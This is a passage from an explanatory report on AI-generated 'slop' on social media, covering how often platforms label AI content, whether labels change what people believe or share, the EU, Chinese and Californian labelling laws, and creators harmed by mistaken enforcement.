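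Filters also need a reliable way to identify AI-generated posts. If a feed contains 100 AI-generated posts and the platform labels 60 of them, someone who hides labelled posts will still see the other 40.

### How often do platforms label AI-generated content?

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues carried out the most detailed recent test in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of their search terms were on subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and five were on AI itself. They collected only short videos from Instagram and YouTube. After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 posts with images or videos.

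Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. At least two people judged each post and discussed any disagreements. They identified 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, including some ordinary digital graphics. They classed 75 as deepfakes, meaning realistic content that someone could mistake for authentic.

Of those deepfakes, 43 came from the 400 posts collected through searches for war, politics and similar subjects. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform AI label. The paper's abstract calls these labels platform-applied, but the count also includes labels that creators added through the platforms' tools. The platforms' automatic systems may therefore have detected fewer than 14.

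With so few deepfakes, the true share could be anywhere between about 20% and 47% by chance alone. The researchers counted only content with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had classed as unclear or genuine turned out to have AI labels. The results also can't show how common deepfakes are on these platforms, because the researchers chose search terms likely to find them.

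Among the deepfakes with view counts, the median was 160,000 views, but the average was 8 million because a few had far larger audiences. Two to four weeks after the first check, platforms or users had deleted only four of the 75 deepfakes.

In a separate experiment on 21 September, the researchers used ten AI tools to generate realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded 17 files to the platforms that accepted them and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

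In an October 2025 test, Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts across five platforms. For a similar test in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March test | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17 uploads) |
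| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's apparent improvement comes from comparing tests that used different files. Indicator used three companies' tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten and uploaded only one or two files from each. The file and the upload method can greatly affect whether a platform labels content. YouTube labelled all of Indicator's OpenAI content in March, according to IPTC, a standards body for news metadata, but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test. Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected labelling.

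These tests were fairly easy, because 15 of the 17 files in September still contained detectable provenance signals, which a deceptive post may well lack. The platforms removed most of the signals during processing, although those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read usually survived. A video downloaded from one platform and posted on another may therefore have few signals left for the second platform to detect.

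Automatic labelling seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues recount that AI Forensics' 2025 study of TikTok accounts found that creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' own data, creators added roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, so the platforms added most of the rest. Labels on YouTube posts uploaded from July 2026 onwards also rose sharply. This may be because YouTube began to label realistic AI videos automatically in May, as announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, although more AI uploads could also explain the rise.

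### Do labels change what people believe or share?

A label can appear on many posts without having much effect. In 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed its AI label more than 380 billion times and Instagram more than a trillion times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). Users clicked or otherwise interacted with a label about once per 15,000 displays. People can read a label without clicking it, so this rate doesn't measure how many noticed it or changed their minds.

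Studies disagree about whether AI labels reduce engagement. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes two 2025 studies, one of which found no significant change in engagement and the other little effect on people's stated willingness to engage. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found engagement can fall. The effect may depend on the content. A viewer might stop watching a supposed news clip after learning that it is fake, but keep watching a fake cat video.

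If labels do lower engagement, they will put honest creators at a disadvantage. Suppose a label cuts a creator's views by 10%, and getting caught without one cuts them by half. She gains by hiding her use of AI if the chance of being caught is below 20%. Meta's new rule increases the penalty for hiding it, but a first offender can add the label afterwards, so she may lose few views unless the post would have been most popular in its first few hours.

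Labels help some people recognise AI-generated content and can reduce belief in misinformation, according to research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review. But some of that research finds that labels may also make people more willing to believe unlabelled fakes, presumably because they expect platforms to label anything artificial. Labels can also make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI.

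Whether labels reduce deception overall therefore depends partly on how many fakes get one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that labelling lowers the share of viewers who believe a labelled fake by 20 percentage points but raises the share who believe an unlabelled one by 10 points. If platforms label a third of fakes, the two effects cancel out. If they label 61%, average belief falls by about 8 points. A partial labelling scheme could therefore achieve very little even if each label works.

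### What the law requires

Laws on AI-generated content mostly deal with where it came from and whether it could deceive people, so a company can comply with them while producing or distributing any amount of slop.

| Law | Who must act | Main requirement | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Put machine-readable marks in its output | 2 August 2026, with four more months for existing systems |
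| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Visibly disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks to society | August 2023 for the first large platforms |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Label AI-generated content of all kinds | 1 September 2025 |
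| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, and later large platforms | Add provenance signals; platforms must show them to users | August 2026 for providers; January 2027 for platforms |

Article 50 also requires professional users to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. A creator who earns money from her videos would probably count as a professional, but many people who post deepfakes for fun would not.

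Article 50 doesn't directly require social media platforms to label posts. Their main responsibilities come from the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and other public interests. The Act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this, but platforms can choose other reasonable and effective measures. They also have to enforce their own rules, so a platform that requires creators to label realistic AI content shouldn't ignore those who don't.

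Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, something is a deepfake if it realistically resembles people, objects or events that exist or could plausibly exist, and could make someone think it was authentic. A fake video of a flooded street could therefore qualify even if the street doesn't exist, but a video of a dragon or a cartoon kitten generally wouldn't. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it hard to apply these criteria consistently, especially to videos that mixed real and generated clips.

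China's rules cover much more. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* describes China as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every type of AI-generated content in public online spaces. Platforms there must check files for provenance signals and mark content they know or suspect to be AI-generated. The kitten video would need a label in China, but its maker could still post hundreds of similar videos.

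California relies more on provenance signals. Large AI providers must add hidden marks to images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for checking them. Large platforms will have to detect such signals and show them to users from January 2027. The law doesn't cover AI-generated text.

Understandably, none of these laws bans low-quality content. The professional editors in Shaib and colleagues' study barely agreed on which texts were slop, so a ban would give officials wide discretion to suppress things they disliked. Labelling laws could still reduce slop indirectly if platforms used the labels to demote it or viewers used them to filter their feeds.

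It is too early to measure the effect of Article 50, and the public data on platform enforcement are poor. The EU's database of moderation decisions can't be searched specifically for AI labels on the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied. Only Instagram's records allowed a useful breakdown of action against synthetic media. They show that Instagram removed or demoted nearly all the items in that category, but not how many it missed.

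### Human creators penalised by mistake

Many slop videos have no human presenter, because a voiceover and generated clips are cheaper to make. Many human creators also stay off camera, for privacy or because they make ambient videos or narrated explainers. Constantin reports that YouTube has adjusted its algorithm to favour videos with human faces, which hurts these creators even if they never use AI.

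Some have hired cheap on-camera hosts in response. Doctor NOS, a creator with 1.7 million subscribers, said that most people who make similar videos without showing their faces were losing their pay. Constantin's article, which includes this remark, does not show how many human creators YouTube has penalised by mistake, or whether not showing their faces was the reason. The loss of income could still be severe for each of them, because YouTube can stop paying an entire channel.

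Removing channels in groups also risks removing legitimate ones, because a media company may use the same templates, upload schedule and software for several channels, which could look like coordination. The 50,000 groups Google terminated averaged only 2.6 channels each, so they weren't all large spam networks. Mathur and colleagues say their system has safeguards for creators, but restoring a channel removed by mistake won't recover the views it lost while offline.

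Incorrect labels can also do harm. Some creators who avoid AI have found AI labels on their work, and worry about losing their audience's trust or breaking contracts with brands that prohibit AI, according to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026). YouTube lets creators change a label they consider wrong, with exceptions such as videos made with its own AI tools and files whose metadata identifies them as fully AI-generated. Dishonest creators may be able to use this option to remove correct labels.

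### Platforms promote the tools too

Several platforms that limit AI-generated content also encourage people to make it. Constantin reports that YouTube has added Google's Gemini Omni video model to its Shorts Remix feature and its YouTube Create app. Snapchat exempts videos edited with its own AI tools from its restriction. Meta is still investing heavily in AI and has built its chatbot into Facebook and Instagram.

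These policies can be consistent if the tools help people make good videos and the restrictions catch bad ones. But the companies benefit when people use their tools, which also make slop cheaper to produce. Higgsfield AI, an independent video company, generates 4.5 million videos a day, according to Constantin. Even if users post only a small fraction of them, platforms that remove channels still face a huge supply of new videos.

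LinkedIn has done more than the other platforms to reduce how much its own tools add to AI slop. 404 Media reports that LinkedIn had removed its AI writing assistant from the post button by the time Pangram published its browsing data. People can still paste in text from ChatGPT, but the site no longer offers to write a post for them when they start one.
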